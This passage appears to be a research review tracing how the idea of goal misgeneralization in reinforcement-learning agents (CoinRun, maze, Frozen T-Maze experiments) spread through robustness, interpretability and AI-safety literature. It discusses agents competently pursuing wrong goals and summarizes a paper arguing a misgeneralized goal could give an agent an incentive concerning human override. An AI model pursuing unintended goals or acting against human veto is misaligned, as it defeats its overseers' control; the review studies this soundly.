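Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) make a typical passing citation in *Bad Habits*. They study spurious correlations that an agent's own behavior helps to create, and they mention Langosco and colleagues for contrast. They write that the earlier work showed agents "may use certain environment features as proxies for choosing their actions", and that the experimenters had introduced those features intentionally. This describes cues for action, but the ICML paper was about proxies for a goal. The claim that the experimenters introduced the features also fits the cheese better than the coin, because OpenAI chose the coin's usual position.

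The other four passing citations use vocabulary that sounds closer to alignment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) cites the coin result as evidence that generating diverse levels "does not prevent misalignment", and discusses misalignment and shortcut learning under one heading. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) cites the same result for "misaligned policies" that rely on shortcuts and so fail to learn the intended task. In these passages, a misaligned policy is one that doesn't fit its task, and the passages don't discuss what a capable system might do with a wrong goal. Counting the citing papers that contain the word "misalignment" would therefore overestimate how far that concern had spread.

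*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) is closer to the original idea. It defines "goal misalignment" as optimizing a side-goal that agrees with the target goal during training but not at test time. The researchers found an example in the video game Pong. The opposing paddle is programmed to follow the ball, so an agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball. However, they call this shortcut learning, and the harms they expect from it are poor generalization and unintuitive failures.

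The hardest paper to classify is *HackAtari* (2024), which introduces modified Atari games for testing and training agents. Its introduction describes shortcut learning as exploiting superficial correlations in the training data, and says that in deep reinforcement learning this behavior "is referred to as goal misgeneralization". On this account, the CoinRun agent has learned a sub-goal instead of the true objective. A figure shows both the CoinRun and Pong agents as examples of misalignment.

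*HackAtari* arguably adopts the distinction, since it uses the term and separates what the agent pursues from what its designer wanted. But shortcut learning is a broader category. It also includes, for example, a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them, which isn't competently pursuing a goal.

Pong illustrates the problem with treating the two as the same. Suppose the opponent stops following the ball, and the agent puts its paddle in the wrong place and misses. The agent may have the wrong goal, having learned to line up with the opponent for its own sake, or it may still be trying to return the ball but have lost a capability, because following the opponent was its only way of locating the ball. The score is equally bad in both cases, and telling them apart would take something like the permeable wall in CoinRun.

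The other work that *HackAtari* cites for the term is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), which studied reward functions learned from people's stated preferences. Irrelevant features and noise in the preferences made it more likely that a program would learn the wrong reward, and policies that optimized such a reward scored well by the learned measure but badly by the true one. Unlike the CoinRun agent, these policies were trained on a mistaken reward. By grouping the two cases, *HackAtari* drops the condition that the training reward be correct, which had distinguished goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification.

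For these reasons it counts here as a passing example. A more generous reader could reclassify both it and the concept bottleneck paper, leaving three passing examples and eight papers that adopt the distinction. The tally overstates how many separate groups responded in this way. All four papers that discuss misalignment use the Pong example, and the two from 2025 credit it to Delfosse and colleagues, so they look more like one line of work than four independent readings of the founding papers.

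### Keeping skills and goals apart

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) distinguishes ideas that *HackAtari* treats as one. Its review of related work says that earlier researchers had studied causal confusion, a model's reliance on spurious correlations in its training data, as a cause of "complete failure to learn goal-directed behavior". It adds that causal confusion can also make agents optimize for incorrect goals, and gives the coin as an example. On this view, spurious correlations can cause an agent to lose a skill or to acquire the wrong goal. A robustness researcher could accept that without giving up any existing theory.

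*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) builds a training method on a modified version of the ICML paper's definition. It drops the comparison between agents and devices, so a policy only has to appear to be optimizing another goal, while acting capably and earning a low reward, to meet the definition.

The conditions for the failure also differ. Langosco and colleagues required both diverse training and a proxy goal, while the 2024 version requires only a proxy or a training environment that is not diverse enough. Diversity, which the original definition required for the failure, is now treated as preventing it. The change has a reasonable basis, since more varied coin positions did fix the CoinRun agent's failure. But an agent trained on too few levels may be unable to play new ones, so the revised condition no longer distinguishes goal failures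 from a lack of capability.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theory paper on getting an AI system to report what it knows, restates goal misgeneralization more carefully. It begins with what it terms "goal-environment ambiguity". Two goals are ambiguous if nobody could tell them apart from behavior during training, although they lead to different behavior elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization then means that, on the new distribution, the agent's policy is very suboptimal for the intended utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is), but the agent is robustly capable with respect to some other utility function, so its failure is "not just a capability failure".

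This avoids the calculation over all possible agents and devices that made the earlier formal definition hard to apply. But almost any behavior, including walking into a wall, is optimal under some utility function, so a definition that appeals to some other utility function is informative only if it restricts which functions count. The ICML paper included a prior over goals for this purpose.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* measures a loss of skill separately from a change of preference. The researchers trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape. Some agents trained on one object, and others on two in succession. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 trials for each of 276 possible pairs. They recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither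 within 200 steps. An agent that can no longer navigate will tend to reach neither.

They also tested whether the agents' choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. For each of 108 agents, they used part of the data to score every object, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in pairs left out of the scoring. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, even though training had not required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. This result supports talking about an agent's goals better than a test with a single misplaced coin does.

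The agents' preferences depended on their whole training history, because features of the first training object kept some of their value after training on the second. Shape usually mattered more than color, but color mattered more in the yellow-gem trial by Langosco and colleagues, so the stronger feature may vary with the setup. The paper gives the multi-stage training of today's leading AI systems as a reason for studying the question, and cites alignment research in its opening paragraph.

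The remaining two papers that adopt the distinction have direct ties to the people who introduced it. Krueger co-authored the workshop paper by Dorn and colleagues, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which proposes a training objective, thanks Langosco and Shah. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), from the University of Bath, is the one clear case of reuse and takes up the yellow gem experiment. Outside safety research and people with known ties to the original group, the best evidence that the distinction spread is the paragraph on reward confusion and the altered definition in the paper on feedback from language models. This is little evidence, and it is unclear from either text whether its authors were already interested in alignment.

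### From toy games to arguments about advanced AI

All four papers that use the results as a premise come from safety or governance. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give the fullest reason for caring about the distinction. They imagine a policy that plans by using one model to predict the consequences of its actions and another to evaluate them. Either model can be wrong in an unfamiliar situation. Better predictions will usually make the policy more competent, but if its evaluations are systematically biased, it will pursue the wrong goal more competently. Methods that normally improve generalization might therefore be useless or even harmful.

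If that is right, robustness researchers cannot treat goal misgeneralization as one more case for their existing tools. But the founding experiments do not show this. An ordinary remedy, randomizing the coin's position in a few levels, worked well, and the CoinRun agent did not plan with separate models of this kind. Ngo and his co-authors present such policies as a source of intuitions and say they want to analyze the problem more broadly.

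Later arguments use the same experiments to support broader claims. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing systems made up of many AI agents, calls them the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". It describes the coin, cheese and keys results accurately, but concludes that capabilities generalize while goals do not. The experimenters chose training conditions in which a proxy would earn the reward, and their results support the weaker claim that goals can fail to generalize even when capabilities do.

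*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, and uses the results to answer one possible objection, that designers can simply give the agent a benign goal. It replies that an agent "will not reliably do what the human meant by it", so a goal about human welfare may become a different goal during learning, and that different goal can give the agent an incentive concerning the human veto. This reply requires only that such a failure be possible, which the experiments support at least for small agents. The paper also distinguishes goal misgeneralization from mesa-optimization, as Langosco and colleagues had asked readers to do.

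*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also describes the coin experiment to support its premise that an AI system can learn the wrong goal even if its designers specify the right one perfectly.

### Work that passes over the coin

Some research doesn't cite the founding papers, though it is close enough to them that a citation would have been natural. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on easy CoinRun levels and adapted them to harder ones. They introduce CoinRun as a game of overcoming obstacles and collecting "the coin located at the end of the level". The changes they then describe are to the background colors, obstacles and enemies. Their introduction does not mention that the agent may have learned to reach the end of the level rather than to collect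 the coin.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) continues the research on correlations that agents create for themselves, but its review of related work no longer mentions either founding paper. The contrast with Langosco and colleagues was useful for introducing the idea in 2023 but was evidently no longer needed.

The closest thing to a robustness paper in the search results was *Seeing is not Believing* (2023). It is not in the tally because it is unclear whether it cites the work. It appeared a year after the ICML paper and introduced eight driving and robot-manipulation tasks, on the grounds that no existing benchmark dealt with spurious correlations in what a reinforcement learning agent observes. The coin and cheese levels contain such a correlation, though they cover far fewer situations than a robustness researcher would want from a benchmark. *Seeing is not Believing* compares agents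 by the reward they earn before and after a shift, which does not separate goal failures from capability failures.

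## Did researchers on generalization see a new problem or a familiar one?

Researchers who studied generalization had good reason to find the coin experiment familiar. Others had described at least four problems that fit it before Koch and colleagues posted their preprint in May 2021.

### Earlier descriptions of the failure

One description comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. In 2016, Amin and Singh distinguished two sources of ambiguity in such inferences, and Langosco and colleagues apply their analysis to the coin. First, some reward functions always lead to the same decisions. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, changes no decision. Second, some reward functions lead to the same behavior in every situation observed so far but to different behavior elsewhere, as "get the coin" and "get to the end of the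 level" do. From the standard levels alone, an observer could not tell which of these goals an agent was pursuing, and an agent could not learn which one its designer meant.

Research on imitation learning, in which a program copies recorded behavior, supplied another description. In 2019 de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine used the term causal confusion for a learner that mistakes a side effect for a cause. In their example, a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A program that learns from recordings made inside the car can predict braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. This is useless when the program has to decide for itself whether to brake for a pedestrian.

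In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped many failures of neural networks under the name shortcut learning, where a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. The same year D'Amour and colleagues described underspecification. They trained models repeatedly, changing little more than the random seed, and the models scored equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently under stress tests. The coin agents differ slightly, because their failure was consistent across random seeds. Something more systematic than chance determined which of the two goals they learned, presumably the inductive bias to which Langosco and colleagues attribute the failure.

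All four descriptions concern why a system learns the wrong rule, not what it does once that rule stops working. An agent that relied on a shortcut in training might later freeze, wander about or run skillfully to the wrong place. All three would count as shortcut learning, but only the last would count as goal misgeneralization. A researcher who mainly wants to know why generalization fails therefore has little use for the newer term.

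### A survey organized by what changes

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research area to which the coin experiment belongs. "Zero-shot" means that an agent gets no further training in the environments used to test it. The survey's final text, from January 2023, cites neither the 2021 preprint nor the two papers from 2022. The lead author, Robert Kirk, knew the work, since Langosco and colleagues thank Kirk for feedback on their drafts. Kirk may have considered it outside the survey's scope, which was benchmarks and training methods, but the survey's classification also has no obvious category for agents that learn the wrong goal.

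Kirk and colleagues treat a game such as CoinRun as a collection of environments. A variable called the context picks out one of them, such as the level generated by a particular random seed. The context determines everything about the level except which actions are available. A generalization problem has one set of contexts for training and another for testing. The survey classifies environments by what the context can change: the starting state, the observations, the reward function, or the dynamics (how the world responds to actions). Of the 55 environments it lists, 42 vary the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, and most vary more than one.

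Moving the coin changes the starting state but not the reward function, since touching the coin still earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. The experiment therefore belongs to the most common category, which Kirk and colleagues also consider one of the easier ones. Their survey discusses goals under reward variation, where the designer changes the task and usually has to tell the agent what the new task is. The survey's categories describe environments, so they don't cover a goal that an agent has picked up by itself, which is a property of the agent.

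The usual measures don't reveal a wrong goal either. Researchers in this area report the average return (total reward) on the test contexts, often along with the generalization gap, which is the difference between a policy's average return R in training and in testing:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{train}) - R(\pi, \text{test})$$

Suppose two agents both average 10 points in training. After the coin moves, one falls into the first pit and the other runs to the end of the level without touching the coin. Both score 0, so both have a gap of 10. Kirk and colleagues were dissatisfied with single scores and recommended testing agents on several sets of contexts to show which kinds of change they can handle. Such tests could show that moving the coin lowers scores more than changing the background does, but they still wouldn't record where the agent went.

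The survey makes the coin result unsurprising. When a feature takes values in testing that it never took in training, Kirk and colleagues see "no reason to expect a policy to generalise correctly to entirely unseen values" with standard methods. They also object to benchmarks like Procgen, in which a researcher controls only a random seed and can't vary one feature at a time. Langosco and colleagues had to modify the games to move the coin, which is the kind of control Kirk and colleagues ask designers to build in. A reader of the survey could well have designed the coin experiment and predicted that the agent would do badly, but not that it would still act so competently.

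Kirk and colleagues come closest to separating goals from skills when they discuss robots that learn a reward function from human demonstrations. They write that the learned reward function has to generalize to new environments during training, and that the policy trained on it has to generalize again at test time. In their account, only the policy has to generalize when a designer writes the reward function by hand, as in CoinRun. But the coin experiment suggests that something like the problem of generalizing the reward function remains, because the agent still has to learn what the reward is for.

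### Habits in a frozen maze

Suau and colleagues place their work on "policy confounding" in the same area and cite the survey for it. Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left of a small maze, where it sees a green or purple signal, and has to walk to the goal of the same color at the far right. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent sees its location at every step and the signal only at the start, but it can remember what it has seen.

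Early in training, the agent needs to remember the signal. Then it settles on a route for each color, going up from the start after a green signal and down after a purple one. From that point on, its location is a proxy for the signal, because an agent on the upper route must have seen green. The agent can forget the signal, look only at where it is, and still earn the maximum reward.

In the test version, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze makes the agent slip from the upper route to the lower one or vice versa. The agent can still reach both goals, so it could recover if it remembered the signal. An agent that relies on its location instead heads for the goal at the end of its new route, which is the wrong one. Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, the algorithm that Langosco and colleagues had used, and tested them on the ice at intervals. Scores on the ice rose at first,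 then fell as the agents committed to their preferred routes. The agents had behaved correctly in both versions of the maze, but lost that ability in the icy one while training continued to go well.

To check that the agents were ignoring the signal, the researchers changed it from green to purple in an agent's record of past observations and measured how much its choice of action changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the agent's actions near the upper end of the maze. By 100,000 steps, this influence had disappeared, while the signal's influence at the starting point had grown. This measurement is more direct evidence of what an agent relies on than a low test score.

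The formal definition of policy confounding uses the do-operator from causal inference, which represents setting a variable by intervention instead of merely observing it. For an agent that follows the best policy π, the reward at the green goal depends on how the agent came to be there:

$$R^{\pi}(L = \text{green goal}) = +1, \qquad R^{\pi}(\text{do}(L = \text{green goal})) = \pm 1$$

Here L is the agent's location. If the agent walked to the green goal by following its policy, the signal must have been green and the reward is +1. If someone placed the agent there, the signal could have been either color. An agent's picture of its situation is confounded when observing and intervening lead to different predictions about either rewards or what happens next. The policy creates the correlation between location and signal, since the two would not be reliably linked if the agent moved at random.

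On this basis, Suau and colleagues distinguish their case from the coin experiment, where they say the experimenters had made features "artificially correlate with the agent's objectives". The contrast makes goal misgeneralization look more widespread. Langosco and colleagues had written that goal misgeneralization requires a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training. A designer might find such a proxy by inspecting the levels, but not in the T-Maze, where the proxy appears only after the agent has learned to do the task well.

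The agent on the ice walks efficiently to a goal of the wrong color, which fits the description of an agent pursuing a wrong goal. It could equally well still be aiming for the correct goal but have forgotten which one that is, which would be a failure of memory. Suau and colleagues avoid the question by calling the behavior a habit. Yet an example in their appendix would suit a paper on goal misgeneralization. An office robot fetches coffee by a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and returns with a photocopy instead of coffee. They classify this as a failure of "out-of-trajectory" generalization, meaning that the robot fails to cope with an unusual route through the same environment.

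Their remedies all widen the range of routes in the training data. PPO learns only from its current policy's behavior. DQN, an older method that also learns from stored experience, still performed well on the ice when it stored 100,000 experiences but got worse when it stored only the latest 10,000. Making it take random actions 10% of the time restored its performance. Overriding 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in the T-Maze, but random noise wasn't enough in another maze, Key2Door.

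Suau returned to Key2Door in 2025 to study the advantage function, which many training methods already use. These methods make an action more likely according to how much credit it receives. The credit can be the action's Q-value, the total reward that the agent expects after taking it. It can also be the advantage, which subtracts the average value V of the agent's situation:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

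Researchers usually subtract the average because it makes learning less noisy. Suau proved that it also shrinks the credit for whatever the agent does routinely. If Φ(s) is the part of state s that the agent pays attention to, then

$$A(s,a) = \bigl(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\bigr)\bigl(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\bigr)$$

where P is how often the agent is in state s and takes action a, among all the cases that look the same to it, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other cases. The more common a case is, the closer the first factor gets to zero.

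In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key from the start of a corridor and then open a door at the far end. During training, an agent that follows the best route always has the key by the time it gets near the door. In the test, it starts beside the door without the key. An agent that relies on location tries to open the door anyway. The table shows how the credit for trying the door changes as the agent improves, assuming that it uses only its location.

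| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key beside the door | Advantage of trying the door with the key | Advantage of trying it without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-values stay at 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. So an agent that learns from Q-values gets full credit almost every time it tries the door, and has little experience that would teach it to check for the key. With advantages, the agent soon gets almost no credit for success, and the rare failure counts heavily, so the key still affects what it learns.

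PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of three small mazes, while those trained on Q-values did badly in the test versions. Suau suggests that PPO, which uses advantages by default, had failed earlier because most implementations rescale the advantages in each batch of data, which cancels the effect. Agents trained with this rescaling failed again. Suau and colleagues had designed the same three mazes earlier to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

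This method couldn't have fixed the original coin agents, because it gives more weight to rare experiences and all of their training levels had the coin at the end. It might help if a few levels had the coin elsewhere, though Suau did not test this. By 2025 the research had progressed from a definition to a proof and a practical recommendation without relying on the concept of a goal.

### Does a wrong goal need its own category?

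Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is a natural category because, like failures on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network), it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. The claim about causes is weak because the two they name, a proxy that works in training and an inductive bias that favors it, are nearly the definition of a shortcut. Their case for a separate category therefore has to depend on the problems goal misgeneralization poses.

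The most important of these is that an agent competently pursuing a wrong goal can do worse than one acting at random. Langosco and colleagues claim that such an agent can reach "arbitrarily bad states", citing theoretical work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Their own games could not demonstrate this, since the lowest possible score in CoinRun is zero. The Frozen T-Maze illustrates it better. Ignoring step penalties, an agent that chose a goal at random would average 0, while one that slipped on the ice and relied on its location would score −1 every time.

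An image classifier can do worse than chance if the correlation it relies on is reversed in the test data, and explaining this doesn't require talking about goals. Unlike a classifier, which makes one wrong judgment, an agent can take hundreds of steps toward a bad result and overcome obstacles along the way, so a more skilled agent does more harm.

*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* argues that better predictions can help a planning agent reach the wrong states if its evaluations are biased. PlaNet, a system Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2018, has separate models for prediction and evaluation. It considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each with its transition model and estimates the total reward with its reward model. The example shows that the separation is realistic, but it doesn't show that PlaNet has failed in this way.

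Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, recommend world models as a neglected way to improve generalization. They expect planning with a world model to help especially with new reward functions, "if the reward function is available during planning". That condition explains most of the apparent disagreement. Better predictions help an agent that can consult the correct reward function, but they can do damage if the agent has to rely on a flawed estimate of it. A robustness researcher might reply that the reward model is also learned, so making it generalize is the same kind of work. That seems right, but the two models still need to be measured separately, and improving one can make the other's failures worse.

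Langosco and colleagues think that researchers can measure capabilities and goals separately in reinforcement learning, because capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding the reward. They consider this much harder for classifiers. A network that labels a grassy field "cow" might be either bad at recognizing cows or good at recognizing grass. An agent that jumps over six obstacles on its way to the wrong place gives much more evidence of skill.

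DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* gave up some of this advantage by extending the concept beyond reinforcement learning while requiring that the model be capable of the intended goal. Shah and colleagues admit that it is "quite challenging" to define a capability for a neural network, and call their definition provisional. The T-Maze agent, for example, once used the signal correctly and still has the memory to do so, but its policy no longer uses the signal. Whether it is still capable of reaching the right goal depends on how capability is defined.

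Another difficulty is that any behavior is consistent with many goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that their CoinRun agent might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall instead of simply moving right. They answered with the permeable wall, which the agent passed through without stopping. More generally, if two goals would lead to different behavior in some situation, an experimenter can create that situation. If no situation separates them, it makes no practical difference which one the agent has. But no finite set of experiments can rule out every alternative, so a claim about an agent's goal remains a hypothesis that the agent's behavior in a new environment could refute. Claims about shortcuts have the same weakness, since showing that a classifier relies on grass does not exclude every other feature that goes with grass.

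Some researchers doubt that capability failures and goal misgeneralization can be separated in practice. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about agents that plan by setting targets for themselves. It calls the distinction "a sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint" but adds that its research was not built on it. Its method teaches an agent to recognize targets it cannot reach. The agent has to understand its own abilities to do this, which is a matter of capability, and it then adopts fewer bad targets, which reduces goal misgeneralization. The two problems overlap when targets are unreachable, but the overlap is less clear for the end of a CoinRun level, which the agent can reach easily and should not be aiming for.

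*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) raises a similar doubt from within the literature on AI risk. It calls the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak, even though distribution shift is common, and points out that in real settings a wrong goal may often cause capabilities to fail too. It argues that developers would then be unlikely to deploy systems with badly wrong goals, because the systems would visibly fail. This is reassuring only if developers test a system under the conditions that expose its goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have passed any number of tests on new levels with the coin in its usual place.

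The remedy is perhaps the best argument for treating the problem as familiar. Placing the coin at random in a few training levels greatly reduced the failure, and varying the routes did the same for habits in the T-Maze. Kirk and colleagues describe randomizing the training environment as a standard technique that is especially effective when researchers know how the test environment will differ. But researchers don't always know this in advance, as with the fixed coin in CoinRun.

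Thinking about goals can help a designer choose what to vary. The designer can ask what other goals would have earned the agent the same reward, then build levels in which pursuing those goals fails. Langosco and colleagues had something like this in mind when they proposed studying which proxies agents tend to learn, to find out what kinds of diversity are most useful. The list of alternatives is short for a coin in a video game, but they expect proxies to be common and hard to predict in the complex tasks that worry them. A designer who overlooks a proxy will not think to vary it.

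## Did the test environments become a shared benchmark?

A benchmark lets researchers compare methods without working together. It needs a fixed protocol for training and testing, a common metric, directly comparable published scores, and users beyond the people who built it. The modified CoinRun and maze games have been used by other researchers, but they mostly lack the other three features.

Langosco and colleagues made reuse easy by releasing the games as a software package, procgenAISC, along with their training code. By the end of 2024, at least five outside groups had worked with the coin game, the maze game or agents trained on them.

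### Four ways to score a moved coin

Four papers report results for CoinRun with the coin moved, and each measures something different.

| Paper | Reported measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | How often the agent misses the coin and reaches the end | An agent that cannot see the coin |
| *Goal Misgeneralization* | Average reward out of 10 over 1,000 episodes | The same agent with the coin invisible |
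| Armstrong and colleagues | Share of 50,000 levels in which the agent takes the coin | A policy that always moves right |
| Trinh and colleagues | Average reward at each rate of asking for help, over 1,000 levels | An agent without help, and one trained on the test levels |

Some of these measures are easy to convert. If the coin is worth 10 points, for example, an average reward of 6 means the agent took it in 60% of levels. Langosco and colleagues' measure is harder to convert because it leaves out agents that die on the way. The team counted these capability failures separately, but only on levels like those used in training, so the count would miss any loss of skill caused by moving the coin.

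An appendix to DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* contains the earliest replication. The researchers trained agents with V-MPO instead of PPO and varied how far from the end of the level the coin could appear. An agent trained with the coin at the end typically ignored a coin in the middle, but one trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in it.

The agent in DeepMind's replication earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it took coins only by accident. The original agents had done slightly better than accident would explain. The different algorithms might account for this difference, but nobody has run both under the same conditions.

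Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used *CoinRun* to test a remedy called the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), a proprietary method from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. They too had to distinguish whether an agent took the coin by accident or on purpose. They first trained a standard agent with the original procedure and tested it on levels with the coin in random places. It took the coin in 59.13% of them.

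That success rate is misleading by itself, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The team's baseline policy chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It used no information from the screen, yet it collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. The standard agent did only 3.63 percentage points better.

With 50,000 test levels, chance in the choice of levels cannot explain that difference. But the difference doesn't show that the agent was aiming for the coin. The baseline policy does nothing to avoid monsters or lava, and an agent that survives longer will run into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues thought longer survival could explain the whole advantage, and they checked by watching the agent play. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it. A better baseline would have been the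 same agent with the coin made invisible, because only its view of the coin would change.

The ACE agent took the coin in 71.70% of levels, 16.20 points above the baseline. It reached this score in several steps:

1. It learned from the training levels which images came with a reward and which did not.
2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly by moving right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward there.
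3. The algorithm compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen function as its reward.

The standard agent had none of the information from steps 2 to 5. Armstrong and colleagues write that ACE uses "no new reward information in the new environment", and the game itself never gave the agent a reward there. But the person's choice between the two candidates settled the one question that the training levels had left open. A "prudent" version of ACE, which pursued the average of the two candidates without that choice, took the coin in 65.42% of levels. That is the fairer figure for a method without human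 guidance.

Even the prudent version had seen the new levels before its test. This is reasonable, since a deployed system would collect such images anyway. But the original agents, apart from those trained with some randomized coins, saw no levels with moved coins before testing, so the ACE agent was solving an easier problem. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that even the standard agent's score is quite different from the one in the original paper, which used another baseline. Since ACE is proprietary, other groups cannot simply run it on their own levels.

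Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used the procgenAISC levels to study agents that can ask a supervisor what to do. Their main result is a set of curves of reward against the share of steps on which the agent asks, and no point on them is directly comparable with ACE's 71.70%.

Trinh and colleagues' investigation of what the agent perceives is more useful for understanding the original failure. They trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. One received the game screen and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the screen. It asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and it seemed to have learned to ask near ledges, where coins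 often were. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all.

That conclusion fits DeepMind's result with the invisible coin, but the evidence is indirect, since the second controller may have failed to use information that was there. If the conclusion is right, the standard example of goal misgeneralization is harder to classify. DeepMind's definition requires that a little extra training be enough for the agent to do the intended task well, and a network that has never learned to notice the coin might not meet that requirement. A robustness researcher could reasonably attribute this agent's failure to its perception rather than its goal.

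### What the maze agents were pursuing

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always somewhere in a 5×5 region at the top right of the maze. The agent did respond to the cheese, reaching it in about 71% of roughly 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split.

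A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it, so cheese that looked close attracted the agent more. The researchers concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one prevails. Dorn and colleagues tried to explain their own agents' mixtures of goals by unintended instructions, or "implicit goal conditioning", and closeness to the cheese may be an example of this.

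Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network processes the maze in 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers called activations. In 11 of these channels, high values appeared at the cheese's position, wherever it was in the maze. The researchers replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

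The researchers could also steer the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and moving the real cheese was more effective than any of the edits. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

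In these experiments, changing one internal quantity changes where the agent goes. This is better evidence that a trained network has something like a goal than its route through a maze could be. The experiments also show that an agent can represent the intended goal and still stop pursuing it in some situations, which a benchmark that gave each agent a single success rate would not reveal.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* began by rerunning the original code for the test in which an agent chooses between a yellow gem and a red line. It found that the game shrinks each image from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before the agent sees it, which made lines vanish about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. An agent that went to the gem may sometimes have been unable to see the line.

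The researchers therefore redrew the objects in pure colors and used 5×5 mazes without dead ends. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the vanishing lines did not fully explain the preference.

The better explanation is that the agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent trained to find a yellow line can therefore learn to detect it in either channel. When offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem. Someone who had tried only the green line might have reported that agents care about shape. In a version with black backgrounds, the strength of an agent's preference for green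 lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line.

Agents relied on different channels depending on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Some effects of the seed were rare. Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A score based on a few agents could easily miss such behavior, so a benchmark for goals would need many training runs for each method.

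This study also separated goals from skills more carefully than any of the CoinRun papers. It plotted each agent's preference against the average length of its episodes. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. The researchers found that an agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated a rate of 80% as a full preference.

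Their code is public, but the 2026 follow-up on the same question, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, uses 8×8 mazes and different objects. Without a shared benchmark, it is hard to tell whether its agents favored shape because of how networks learn or because of its particular drawings and mazes.

The follow-up's main advance is a method for predicting an agent's preferences from its training history. It describes the agent with a few hidden variables and simulates how training would change them, assuming they move in whatever direction earns more reward. The predictions also held for kinds of training sequence that the researchers had not used to fit the method. These predictions are closer to what a designer needs than a score, because the designer could use them to spot a wrong goal before anyone builds the environment that exposes it.

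### Ordinary Procgen and the newer suites

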